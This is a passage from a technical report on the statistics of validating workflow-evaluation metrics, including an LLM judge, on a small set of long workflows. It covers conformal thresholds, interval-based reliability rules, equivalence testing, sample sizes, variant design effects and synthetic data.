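and the alarm fires on any score at or below it. If the next damaged workflow comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the combined ranking. The chance that the alarm catches it is therefore at least *k* / (*n* + 1), or 95%.

With 19 workflows, *k* is 19 and the threshold is the highest score. With 18, *k* is still 19, but there is no nineteenth score. Keeping the guarantee then requires a threshold above every possible score, so the alarm fires on everything. For the same reason, a 99% guarantee needs 99 workflows.

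Using the whole corpus avoids the problem of the minimum sample size, but the guarantee then doesn't hold for long workflows specifically, because they are too few to affect the overall detection rate much. A separate 95% guarantee for long workflows needs at least 19 of them. The 22 available are just enough, but splitting them at 20 steps leaves groups of nine and 13, which are both too small.

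Even with 22 damaged workflows, the threshold is the highest of their scores, so one that scores 0.97 would set it at 0.97 and probably cause many false alarms. The guarantee is also an average over all the samples the team might have drawn. If scores are continuous, a threshold from 22 workflows has a 32% chance (0.95²²) of catching less than 95% of damaged workflows and a 10% chance of catching less than 90%.

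### The rules applied to 22 long workflows

The table applies each rule to two slopes for missing steps and two invented results for an alarm. The slopes use the borrowed standard deviations. NCHS's interval limits apply only to proportions, so the table extends them by using them for slopes. The conformal rows show whether the 22 workflows are enough to set a threshold with that guarantee, whatever the metric.

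| Rule | Judge's slope, 0.32 | Graph F1's slope, 0.69 | Alarm catches 13 of 22 | Alarm catches 22 of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| evalstats, at least 15 examples | report | report | report | report |
| HEDIS and NCHS, at least 30 | withhold | withhold | withhold | withhold |
| NAEP, at least 62 | withhold | withhold | withhold | withhold |
| NCHS interval limits alone | withhold (width 0.52) | report (0.18) | withhold (0.43) | review (0.15) |
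| Statistics Canada, CV | withhold (39%) | report (6%) | warn (18%) | report (0%) |
| Conformal, 95% guarantee | possible | possible | possible | possible |
| Conformal, 99% guarantee | not possible | not possible | not possible | not possible |

The count rules treat every column the same, however wide its interval. Eight more long workflows would bring the judge to the minimum of 30, but its interval would still be about 0.43 wide. A count rule would then report the judge's slope from 30 workflows and withhold a much more precise Graph F1 slope from 22. The judge would need roughly 180 workflows to match Graph F1's current precision.

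The CV rule makes a different mistake in the last column, where it inherits the zero standard error of a perfect record.

A sensible rule for metric reports would combine a low minimum number of workflows with a limit on absolute interval width. The minimum is useful because a few workflows can give similar results by chance, which makes the interval misleadingly narrow. A minimum of about 15 to 20 seems reasonable, though that is a judgement, not a derived number. The team should base the width limit on the size of the difference that would change its decision.

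A report should usually flag an estimate that fails a reliability rule rather than withhold it. Agencies withhold figures partly because their tables omit intervals, but a report on seven metrics has room to include them. Parker and colleagues also allow analysts to publish an unreliable estimate in a focused report if they justify it and add a footnote. The judge's interval for long workflows is wide but lies entirely below its slopes on shorter ones. Withholding this result would remove the only published sign that the judge may respond less to missing steps in long workflows.

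### What a flagged line should contain

Readers can't tell from a bare asterisk whether the problem is noise, bias or missing data. NCHS requires a footnote that gives the reason. NCQA uses different codes for a denominator that is too small, a result that the plan chose not to report and a rate that is materially biased. It leaves measures with small denominators out of a plan's rating but scores unreported and materially biased ones as zero. If measures with small denominators and measures of benefits that the plan doesn't offer make up more than half the total weight, the plan gets "Partial Data Reported" instead of an overall rating. A team that leaves long workflows out of a metric's overall score should likewise state which lengths the score covers.

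For a workflow metric, a flagged line needs:

- **The count**, in golden workflows rather than variants.
- **The number of sources**, since 22 workflows from one source may say little about others.
- **The range of lengths**, with some indication of where most examples lie, since the reliable range can end well before the longest one, as in METR's notice.
- **The interval**, with the method and any borrowed inputs.
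- **The reason for the flag**, including the limit that the estimate failed.

For the judge, the line could read:

> For missing steps in workflows of 16 or more steps, the estimated slope is 0.32, with a 95% interval of 0.06 to 0.58. This is a t interval that uses standard deviations from the whole corpus. The estimate is based on 22 golden workflows, nine with 16 to 20 steps and 13 with 21 to 41. The number of sources is not published. We flag the estimate because the interval is wider than our limit of 0.30 and the mix of sources is unknown.

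The warning must also stay with the estimate when someone copies it into a slide or summary table. Statistics Canada's *Quality level guidelines based on the CV of a particular estimate* attach the letter M to marginal estimates and U to unacceptable ones. Anyone who publishes a U estimate must also print the agency's disclaimer that conclusions based on the data will be unreliable and most likely invalid.

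## When is a metric validated, and when is it untested?

Rules for flagging an estimate are mostly based on its precision, but whether a team can rely on the metric also depends on how the team will use it. A precisely estimated slope may be enough for tracking a system's quality from month to month but not for blocking a release, and it may not apply to other kinds of workflow.

### A procedure with four verdicts

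A team should first specify which fault the metric is meant to detect, which workflows it will score and what action will follow from the score. The team should then set the minimum sensitivity that would justify that action. It should do this before seeing any results, because afterwards it is easy to pick a minimum that the metric happens to meet. Drug makers validate laboratory tests this way. ICH's *Validation of Analytical Procedures* (2023), the international guideline for such tests, calls for a protocol, written before the study, that states the test's purpose, the aspects of performance to validate and the criteria for each.

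The requirement for validating a metric has to match the action the metric triggers. For an alarm that blocks releases, the requirement must set a minimum detection rate and a maximum false-alarm rate, because a slope doesn't determine either rate.

The team then checks whether its examples represent the intended cases in source, length, shape and type of fault. Representativeness is a matter of degree, so someone has to judge which differences could plausibly affect the metric. If the examples are too different, the metric is untested for that use, even if the interval is narrow. Otherwise, the team compares the interval with the requirement.

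| Do the examples represent the intended use? | Where the 95% interval lies | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | entirely above the requirement | validated |
| Yes | entirely below the requirement | failed |
| Yes | on both sides of the requirement | inconclusive |
| No | anywhere | untested |

Suppose a team requires an alarm to detect at least 80% of damaged workflows and tests it on 22 representative ones. If the team judges the result by its Wilson interval, the alarm fails with 13 or fewer detections and is validated only with all 22. Results from 14 to 21 are inconclusive, because even 21 detections give an interval of 78% to 99%, which includes 80%.

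More examples of the same kind can settle an inconclusive result, but an untested use of the metric needs examples of a different kind.

### Why "no significant difference" is not validation

Finding no significant difference between a metric's behavior on long and short workflows doesn't show that a team's conclusion about the short ones also holds for the long ones. The fewer long workflows there are, the less likely the test is to detect a real difference. With only three, almost any metric would show no significant difference.

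Medical researchers have made this mistake for decades. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100, which gave them a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference they cared about was real. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. Nine years later, *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (Altman and Bland, 2004) gave another example, a study which concluded that removing children's adenoids does not prevent ear infections, although its confidence interval included an 18-point reduction in risk.

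Equivalence testing is the proper way to show that two things are similar. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains a version called two one-sided tests. The researcher chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter. One test checks whether the data rule out a difference below the negative margin, and the other checks whether they rule out a difference above the positive margin. If both differences are ruled out at the 5% level, the true difference is probably too small to matter. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the negative and positive margins.

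An ordinary significance test and an equivalence test together have four possible outcomes, and all four occur in the workflow corpus. The table compares slopes for missing steps by subtracting the shorter stratum's slope from the longer stratum's. These are unpublished calculations that use the borrowed standard deviations and an arbitrary equivalence margin of 0.10.

| Metric and strata | Difference in slope | 90% interval | Significantly different? | Equivalent? |
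|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph F1, 16 or more steps and 8–15 | −0.01 | −0.09 to 0.07 | no | yes |
| Graph F1, 8–15 steps and 5–7 | −0.03 | −0.04 to −0.02 | yes | yes |
| Judge, 16 or more steps and 8–15 | −0.53 | −0.75 to −0.31 | yes | no |
| BERTScore, 16 or more steps and 8–15 | −0.03 | −0.40 to 0.34 | no | no |

BERTScore's scores vary so much that its true slope on long workflows could be anywhere from about −0.05 to 0.69. Lakens calls this outcome "undetermined". BERTScore's two estimated slopes, 0.32 and 0.35, are still almost as close as Graph F1's, 0.69 and 0.70. A team that looked only for significant differences would treat the two metrics alike.

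The margin needs a practical justification. When researchers have none, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect their sample has enough power to detect. That may be a reasonable fallback in psychology, but here it would make the standard depend on the sample size. With 22 long workflows and 80% power, the judge's margin would be about 0.37, so a slope of 0.48 would count as equivalent to 0.85.

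Validating a metric requires showing that it is sensitive enough on long workflows, even if it is more sensitive on them than on short ones. Passing an equivalence test doesn't show this, because a metric that ignores missing steps at every length would also pass.

In drug research, a non-inferiority trial uses a one-sided test to check that a new treatment is not unacceptably worse than an existing one. The European Medicines Agency recommends fixing the margin, which is how much worse the new treatment may be, in the protocol and then requiring the whole 95% interval to lie on the acceptable side of it. The agency warns that no rule for choosing the margin covers every clinical situation. A team testing a metric can use the metric's required sensitivity in place of the margin and compare the long-workflow interval with it directly, leaving short workflows out of the test.

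### What a perfect record allows

An alarm that misses none of 22 damaged workflows could still have a miss rate of up to 12.7%, by the exact calculation used earlier. The rule of three approximates this limit. If an event has not occurred in *n* independent cases, one can be 95% confident that its rate is at most about 3/*n*, which is 13.6% for 22 workflows.

The rule comes from taking logarithms in the exact calculation. For an upper limit of *r*, this gives

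*n* × ln(1 − *r*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *r*, ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r*, so *r* is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this approximation for more than 30 cases, but with 20 cases it is still only slightly too high.

Eypasch and colleagues wrote for surgeons who reported series of keyhole operations in which no patient lost a limb or died from a major blood-vessel injury. Using the rule of three, they found that the true risk could still be as high as 4 in 1,000 for one series and 12 in 100 for another. The second figure implies a series of about 25 patients, which is roughly the number of long workflows.

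The upper limit is useful for checking a requirement, but it is a poor estimate of the miss rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such limits, though meant to be conservative, can have the opposite effect in later decisions. Suppose one alarm missed none of 22 damaged workflows and another missed 50 of 500. The upper limits are 12.7% for the first and about 12.5% for the second, so a team that ranked the alarms by these limits would choose the second. But if all miss rates were equally plausible beforehand, the first alarm has about a 91% chance of having the lower miss rate.

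### The range of a validated method

Analytical chemists attach a range to every validated method. ICH's guideline defines the range as the interval between the lowest and highest results for which the method has suitable precision, accuracy and response. For methods that measure how much active ingredient a product contains, the range typically runs from 80% to 120% of the declared amount. If a method's signal should rise in proportion to the amount, ICH recommends testing at least five concentrations across the range, whereas Kanda and colleagues tested three severities.

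The guideline also lets a company extend the range beyond its data, with a justification, if nobody can make material pure enough to test the full range. Teams with few long workflows would struggle to use this exception, since writing more is expensive but possible.

In chemistry, a method's range refers to the quantity it measures. For a workflow metric, the equivalent quantity is severity, so the corpus covers roughly 10% to 50% and leaves milder damage untested. Workflow length is closer to what chemists call the matrix, which is everything else in the sample. A test that works on a pure substance may fail on a tablet with other ingredients, so ICH wants accuracy demonstrated under normal test conditions, including the matrix. Similarly, a metric's validation should state the range of severities and the lengths, sources and shapes of workflow for which it holds.

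### Verdicts for the 22 long workflows

Kanda and colleagues set no minimum sensitivity. The requirements in the table were invented after the results were known, so the verdicts only illustrate the procedure. "Similar workflows" means long workflows like the 22 in the corpus, with steps deleted in the same way. The intervals again assume that scores for long workflows vary as much as those for the whole corpus.

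| Use | Requirement | Graph F1 | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track missing steps in similar workflows | slope above 0.5 | validated (0.60 to 0.78) | inconclusive (0.06 to 0.58) |
| Same use, stricter requirement | slope above 0.6 | inconclusive (0.60 to 0.78) | failed (0.06 to 0.58) |
| Raise an alarm when 30% of steps are missing | detection rate above 80% | untested | untested |
| Score long, branching industrial workflows | any | untested | untested |

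Graph F1 narrowly misses the stricter requirement, because the lower end of its 95% interval is 0.596 before rounding. With a 90% interval, as in equivalence testing, the lower end would be 0.612 and Graph F1 would pass. The team should therefore also fix the confidence level beforehand.

A Bonferroni correction for all 21 combinations of metric and perturbation widens the intervals. Graph F1's interval becomes 0.53 to 0.85, which is still above 0.5. The judge's becomes −0.11 to 0.75, so its failure to reach 0.6 is no longer conclusive. The judge's interval is still entirely below 0.8, the level that Kanda and colleagues call high sensitivity and that the judge reaches on the corpus as a whole.

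A slope requirement for missing steps also doesn't test how the metric responds to harmless edits. On long workflows, Graph F1 has a slope of 0.38 for rewording, with a calculated interval of 0.18 to 0.58. If the team also required this slope to stay below 0.3, the top of the paper's "low" category, the result would be inconclusive because the interval includes 0.3. Graph F1 would then be validated only for comparisons in which the wording hardly changes, and wording is unlikely to stay that similar after a switch to a new model.

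The alarm is untested because it has no published detection rate for long workflows. Even with a validated slope, it will miss 30% deletions from these workflows if, as calculated earlier, its threshold is too low.

Branching makes the industrial case different in kind. Kanda and colleagues report that simple chains dominate the corpus and only a few workflows have several branches. Their version of Chain F1 compares a candidate with a single ordering of the golden workflow. That is exact for a chain, but some steps in a branching workflow can come in more than one valid order, and a candidate that uses a different one could lose points. Graph F1 discards a matched step if its neighbours differ from those in the golden workflow, so deleting a step where several branches meet can cause many other steps to be discarded. Neither effect would show up clearly in a corpus of chains, however large.

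### Is "untested" the right label?

Kanda and colleagues have a good case for applying one label to all long workflows. They examined 21 slopes without first setting a requirement for them, so any pass or failure depends on a standard chosen afterwards. The sources of the 22 workflows are also unknown, so "validated for 16 or more steps" could be far too broad a claim.

Wrongly trusting a metric also does more harm than wrongly distrusting it, since a team may release a broken workflow and cause an outage rather than just do some unnecessary reviewing. Readers tend to remember a short label and forget its conditions, so they could use even a carefully limited "validated" to justify automatic checks on 30-step incident responses.

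Calling all seven metrics untested on long workflows discards evidence that one of them, the judge, may fail there. The data suggest that the judge separates mild from severe damage much less well on long workflows than on shorter ones, while Graph F1 does about equally well on both. Someone told only that all seven are untested has no reason to trust the judge less than Graph F1.

To reduce false alarms, Kanda and colleagues propose raising an alarm only when the main and supporting metrics both cross their thresholds. For missing steps, the main metric is Graph F1 and the supporting metric is the judge. One of the two possibilities described earlier is that the judge's scores on long workflows start high and barely fall. In that case, requiring both metrics to cross would block correct alarms from Graph F1. A team that knew about the judge's result would at least check for this before combining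 the two.

The paper is also inconsistent in its caution. It cites the stability of Graph F1's slope, including on the 22 long workflows, as evidence that the signal "is not an artifact of small graphs", but calls the divergent slopes from the same workflows unreliable. Sample size alone can't justify treating them differently. Graph F1's estimate is more precise, but the argument for that depends on how much its scores vary, and the paper doesn't make that argument.

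Altman and Bland consider it usually reasonable to reject a new treatment until there is positive evidence for it, but they question whether a lack of clear evidence justifies inaction when public health may be at risk. Similarly, a team can demand strong evidence before relying on a metric but act on much weaker evidence that it fails.

"Untested" is accurate for long industrial workflows but too coarse for the 22 long benchmark workflows in the corpus. A better summary would be: "We have not tested these metrics on long, branching industrial workflows. On 22 long benchmark workflows, Graph F1 responded to missing steps about as strongly as on shorter ones. The judge responded less, and users should check it before relying on it for workflows this long."

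### What each verdict permits

A validated metric can pass or block workflows without human review, but only for the fault and the types of workflow covered by the validation. The system should therefore check a workflow's length and shape before applying the metric's threshold, and send any workflow outside the validated range to a reviewer.

An inconclusive metric can support human review but shouldn't replace it. If its false-alarm rate is known to be low, an alarm is a good reason to look at a workflow first. The absence of an alarm is much less informative, because the metric may miss many faults, so a person should still approve the workflows it passes.

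Teams shouldn't rely on a failed or untested metric for the use in question. A failed metric needs to be repaired, for example by making its rubric refer to the share of missing steps, and then tested again on new examples. An untested metric can run in the background while people review every long workflow. Recording their decisions alongside its scores gradually supplies the missing evidence. This takes little work where long workflows are rare. At the proportions in Kanda and colleagues' corpus, people would review about one workflow in 226.

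A verdict on a metric also stops applying when the metric changes. ICH asks for full or partial revalidation, depending on which aspects of performance the change affects. After moving an alarm's threshold, a team can recompute the detection rate and the false-alarm rate from existing scores. Replacing GPT-4o as the judge could affect every aspect of performance, so the team would have to score the damaged workflows again at every length.

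A laboratory method that is moved to another site also normally needs revalidation or a comparison on representative samples. Similarly, Kanda and colleagues advise teams that adopt thresholds from the published corpus to repeat the perturbations on their own golden workflows.

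## How many long workflows are needed?

Adding long workflows can turn an inconclusive verdict into a clear one. The number needed depends on how much scores vary, how precise the answer has to be and how closely related the examples are. The sample sizes below are calculations, not published results. Those for slopes again use standard deviations from the whole corpus.

### From an interval to a sample size

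The margin of an interval is how far it extends to either side of the estimate. To find how many workflows a slope needs, a team can choose the margin and solve the interval formula for *n*:

*n* = (1.96 × 2.5 × standard deviation of *D* / margin)²

As before, *D* is a workflow's score at 10% severity minus its score at 50%. For missing steps, its standard deviation is about 0.233 for the judge and 0.085 for Graph F1. For a detection rate *p*, the equivalent formula is

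*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / margin²

which is largest when *p* is one half.

| Goal | Long workflows needed |
|---|---|
| Graph F1's slope for missing steps, within 0.10 | 18 |
| Judge's slope for missing steps, within 0.10 | 130 |
| Kendall's tau's slope for compressed steps, within 0.10 | 134 |
| BERTScore's slope for missing steps, within 0.10 | about 380 |
| Detection rate near one half, within 10 points | 96 |
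| Rule out a miss rate above 5%, if the alarm misses nothing | 59 |

With the larger t multiple for small samples, Graph F1 needs 20 workflows instead of 18. The 22 workflows in the corpus are therefore enough for Graph F1, but the judge needs about six times as many. One set of workflows can serve every metric, so it must be large enough for the noisiest metric a team plans to use.

The number of workflows needed depends heavily on the borrowed standard deviations because the formula squares them. If the judge's *D* varied twice as much on long workflows as on the corpus, the team would need 520 workflows instead of 130. If scores at the two severities had a correlation of 0.5, it would need only about 80. The team should compute the standard deviation from the existing 22 workflows before collecting more.

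If a metric's true slope is 0.10 above the requirement, an interval with a margin of 0.10 has only about a 50% chance of lying entirely above the requirement. Raising the chance to 80% means replacing 1.96 with 1.96 + 0.84, which roughly doubles the number of workflows needed, to 265 for the judge and 36 for Graph F1. A metric far from the requirement needs fewer. If the judge's true slope is 0.32 and the requirement is 0.6, about 35 workflows give an 80% chance of showing that it falls short, so thirteen more long workflows might be enough.

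The figure of 59 for the miss rate comes from 0.95^*n* ≤ 0.05, the same calculation as for a perfect record on 22 workflows. But even a good alarm, with a true miss rate of 1%, would catch all 59 only 55% of the time. A team that tests 124 workflows and allows up to two misses can rule out the same 5% miss rate, and the alarm with a 1% miss rate would pass that test 87% of the time. The team has to fix the number of allowed misses in advance, because adding workflows after each miss until the alarm passes would make the test too lenient.

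### Why more variants help little

Long workflows are hard to find, but a team can easily make many damaged variants of each one. For example, it could make ten variants of each of the 22 long workflows, deleting a different random 30% of the steps each time, for a total of 220. These provide far less information than 220 independent examples would, because whatever makes a workflow easy or hard to score affects all its variants.

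To see how much this matters, suppose a team makes *m* variants of each of *k* workflows. Each score has variance *σ*², and two scores from the same workflow have correlation *ρ*. The variance of the sum of one workflow's scores is

*mσ*² + *m*(*m* − 1)*ρσ*²

The first term adds up the *m* variances, and the second adds a covariance of *ρσ*² for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by *m*² gives the variance of the workflow's mean score, and dividing by *k* gives the variance of the mean over all the workflows:

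*σ*² / (*km*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

With *km* independent examples, the variance would be *σ*² / (*km*), so the factor in brackets is the design effect. For 22 workflows with ten variants each and a correlation of 0.5, it is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 220 variants give the same variance as 220 / 5.5 = 40 independent examples.

As *m* grows, the effective sample size approaches *k*/*ρ*, which is 44 here. Adding variants reduces the noise due to the choice of deleted steps, but not the noise due to the choice of workflows.

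| Variants per workflow | Total variants | Worth, if *ρ* = 0.1 | Worth, if *ρ* = 0.5 | Worth, if *ρ* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| 3 | 66 | 55 | 33 | 25 |
| 10 | 220 | 116 | 40 | 27 |
| 100 | 2,200 | 202 | 44 | 27 |
| No limit | – | 220 | 44 | 27.5 |

At a correlation of 0.5, going from one variant per workflow to three helps more than going from three to any larger number. Variants can replace some workflows but not most. To measure a detection rate near one half within 10 points, the team would need 96 workflows with one variant each, 53 with ten variants each, or 48 with an unlimited number.

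A team can't estimate the correlation from the corpus, because the corpus contains only one variant of each workflow for each perturbation and severity. The team can estimate it by using a simple program to make several variants of the same workflow, each with different deletions at the same severity.

The limit of 44 applies to conclusions about long workflows in general. A team that only wants to know how a metric behaves on these 22 workflows can keep making variants, because random variation in which workflows were chosen no longer matters.

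### What happens when benchmark problems share a source

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much precision is lost when examples in real benchmarks are related. One of these benchmarks was GSM-Symbolic, a set of grade-school maths problems in which each template produces many versions of one question. A small language model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, attempted every problem 64 times. Qiu then drew 1,000 sets of 100 problems for each of four designs, all with the same mix of difficulty levels, and recorded how much the model's average success rate varied between sets.

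| Design | Standard deviation of the score, in points | Coverage of the ordinary 95% interval | Coverage when resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 problem each | 2.7 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates, 2 problems each | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates, 5 problems each | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates, 10 problems each | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

The score varied more than three times as much with ten templates as with 100. The ordinary interval treats all problems as independent, so it stayed about 13.5 points wide in every design. With ten templates, it therefore contained the true score only half the time. Differences between templates accounted for about three quarters of the variation. With 20 templates, doubling the number of problems from five to ten per template would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%.

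The usual correction is a bootstrap that resamples whole sources instead of single problems. It uses the sampled sources to estimate how much sources differ, so it works poorly when there are few of them. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories, Qiu drew 40 tasks from eight, four, two or one repositories. The bootstrap's coverage was 91%, 82%, 53% and 0%, respectively. With a single repository, every resample contains the same repository, so the interval has no width.

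Qiu corrects the ordinary interval by estimating the correlation from other data and multiplying the interval's width by the square root of the design effect. For ten templates, the correlation of 0.74 gives a multiplier of √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or about 2.8. The correction raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on the GSM-Symbolic designs with related problems, and to 94% or 95% on SWE-bench. The other data can come from a pilot with several problems from each of at least 15 sources, or from earlier systems' results on the same benchmark. On SWE-bench, results from three earlier systems were nearly as useful as results from ten.

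The remedy worked for the average success rate but not for the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, where coverage was only 76% with ten templates. The pilot for GSM-Symbolic took 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 in one evaluation, so the pilot is worthwhile only if a team reuses the estimate. Qiu also warns against applying one model's correlation to another, because the correlation ranged from about 0.01 to 0.07 across the systems tested on SWE-bench.

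A team with variants of 22 workflows can skip the pilot, average the variants of each workflow, and compute a t interval from the 22 averages. The source datasets are a harder problem, because the long workflows may come from only two or three of the seven, and no resampling method could fix that. A correlation estimated on shorter workflows might help, but Qiu didn't test whether correlations from short examples hold for long ones.

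### Oversampling and allocation

At the proportions in the corpus, a random sample would need about 29,400 workflows to include 130 long ones. The team can instead oversample by searching for long workflows and including a larger share of them than of short ones. Oversampling doesn't make the long stratum less representative, as long as the team selects workflows only by length. But it distorts any average over all lengths, so the team has to weight each stratum in that average by its true share of the corpus.

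Suppose a team can test the judge on 300 workflows. Proportional allocation gives about 232 workflows of 5 to 7 steps, 67 of 8 to 15 steps and 1 long workflow, which is too few to compute an interval for the long stratum's slope. Equal allocation gives 100 of each, and the interval is then about ±0.12. The standard error of the overall slope rises from 0.034 to 0.047, about what 155 proportionally drawn workflows would give, but this is usually worth accepting. A team that already has thousands of short workflows can spend its whole budget on long ones, just as it can give them extra calibration labels.

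Forgetting the weights can bias the results. When Qiu gave each eligible repository the same chance of selection regardless of its number of tasks, the unweighted average was 3 to 4 points too low. Adjusting for task difficulty removed most of the bias. Fixing the mix of sources beforehand is also better than leaving it to chance. On MATH-500, another set of maths problems, Qiu drew each sample from only 12 of 35 combinations of subject and difficulty, and the ordinary interval's coverage fell to 58%, compared with 99% when the mix was fixed.

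Oversampling helps only if it brings in new workflows. Repeating the existing 22 or giving them more weight adds no information about other long workflows. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) resampled existing test data to imitate different populations, such as an older one. The accuracy estimates were off by 16 to 25 points on average across five datasets, because the resampling repeatedly reused a few examples.

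### Collecting new long workflows

The best evidence comes from new workflows from the system that the metric will monitor, because they also have the right sources, tools and branches. A team that runs such a system may already have some. Kanda and colleagues, for instance, store successive versions of each workflow with its troubleshooting guide. Versions of one workflow share most of their steps, so the team should count guides rather than versions.

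If the team cares only about its own current workflows, it may need fewer than the table suggests. Suppose it runs 60 long workflows. Testing all 60 leaves no uncertainty about which workflows are in the sample, and testing a random subset leaves less than usual. The adjusted number is

*n* / (1 + *n*/60)

which turns the judge's 130 into about 41. This treats each workflow's drop in score as fixed, although it also depends on which steps happen to be deleted. Nor does the smaller sample say much about workflows that the team will write next year.

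Writing long workflows specially for the test is quicker, but their wording may be tidier and their structures simpler than in real guides. The writers may also reuse one template, in which case ten workflows could provide little more information than one.

### Joining short workflows

A team could also make long workflows by placing short ones end to end. The corpus has 3,842 workflows with five to seven steps. Joining them in threes would make about 1,280 workflows of 15 to 21 steps without using any twice. That would reduce the judge's margin to about 0.03, but the estimate would be for a different kind of workflow.

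Joined workflows lack dependencies between distant steps. Kanda and colleagues describe long industrial workflows as "branch-rich", but joining three six-step chains gives 18 steps with only two arrows between the chains. Both arrows are arbitrary, since repairing a bicycle, for example, doesn't depend on baking bread first. In a real 18-step incident response, step 3 might record a server's settings so that step 17 can restore them, and the judge has to connect the two steps to see that deleting step 3 is serious. In a joined workflow, every such connection lies within one six-step chain, so the judge is in effect grading three short workflows in one prompt.

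Joined workflows may also be easier or harder for metrics that match steps by meaning, depending on how similar the joined tasks are. Steps about bread are difficult to confuse with steps about bicycles, but three household tasks could contain nearly identical steps such as "go to the kitchen". Joining chains only produces longer chains, so it can't make up for the corpus's shortage of branching workflows.

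These arguments are based on how workflows are built, not on measurements, and suggest that joined workflows are more useful for finding a problem than for ruling one out. If the judge's slope drops on them, length alone is enough to lower it, perhaps because the judge's rubric counts missing steps. If the slope stays near 0.8, the judge can handle 18 steps but might still do poorly on dependencies that span them.

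### Synthetic long workflows

A generative model can produce as many examples of a rare group as a team wants. Van Breugel and colleagues developed a method that does this for tabular data, called 3S testing. It trains a generator on the whole real test set, uses it to produce many examples from the rare group, and measures the system's performance on them. Training several generators and comparing their results gives an uncertainty interval.

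For groups defined by two characteristics, such as race and sex, the average error in estimated performance fell from 20.3 with real test data alone to 11.9 with 3S. Van Breugel and colleagues acknowledge that the generator adds no new information. It applies patterns from the whole dataset to the rare group, so the method depends on much the same assumption as partial pooling. The error also depends on the generator. For one group that made up 1% of the data, it was about 1 point with the best of three generators and 33 with the worst, though standard checks of synthetic data quality did identify the best one.

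With fewer than ten real examples, the 3S intervals spanned 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and van Breugel and colleagues advise collecting more data in such cases. Twenty-two long workflows are more than that, but each is a graph of written steps, which is much harder to imitate than a row of a table.

Later medical studies also found that synthetic data help most where real data are scarce. In *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2025) divided intensive-care patients into 32 groups by age, sex and ethnicity. Large synthetic samples gave better estimates than small real ones in 72% to 84% of the groups.

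The same team then tested classifiers that detect COVID-19 in chest scans (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026, *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*). They scored the classifiers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and about 0 for guessing. In groups with fewer than 1,500 real images, the average error was 0.08 with synthetic images and 0.18 with the small real test set. In larger groups, it was 0.18 with synthetic images and 0.07 with real ones.

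The threshold of 1,500 images corresponds to only about 17 patients, since the small test set had about 90 images per patient. That is close to the number of long workflows. Both studies probably make the synthetic data look better than it is, because the real data used as the ground truth overlapped with the generator's training data.

A large synthetic sample can easily give false confidence. The review *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes research in which treating synthetic data as real biased the estimates and left the intervals badly miscalibrated, because they ignored errors in the generator. Synthetic samples can also have too little variety. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), which is about simulated survey participants, warns that a model can reproduce a minority group's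 average while removing the disagreement within it. A language model that writes long workflows might similarly produce plausible 25-step chains but leave out the unusual branches.

Synthetic workflows have one advantage for this test. It uses a reference and a copy with known damage, so the reference has to be realistic but doesn't have to be the best way to do the task. Checking that it is realistic enough is difficult. A team can compare the metric's slope on synthetic long workflows with its slope on real ones, but the standard error of the difference is at least that of the real slope, which is 0.12 for the judge. Correcting the synthetic slope by subtracting the difference just gives back the estimate from the real workflows. If the judge had a slope of 0.80 on 1,000 synthetic long workflows, the team would still have to explain why it was only 0.32 on the 22 real ones.
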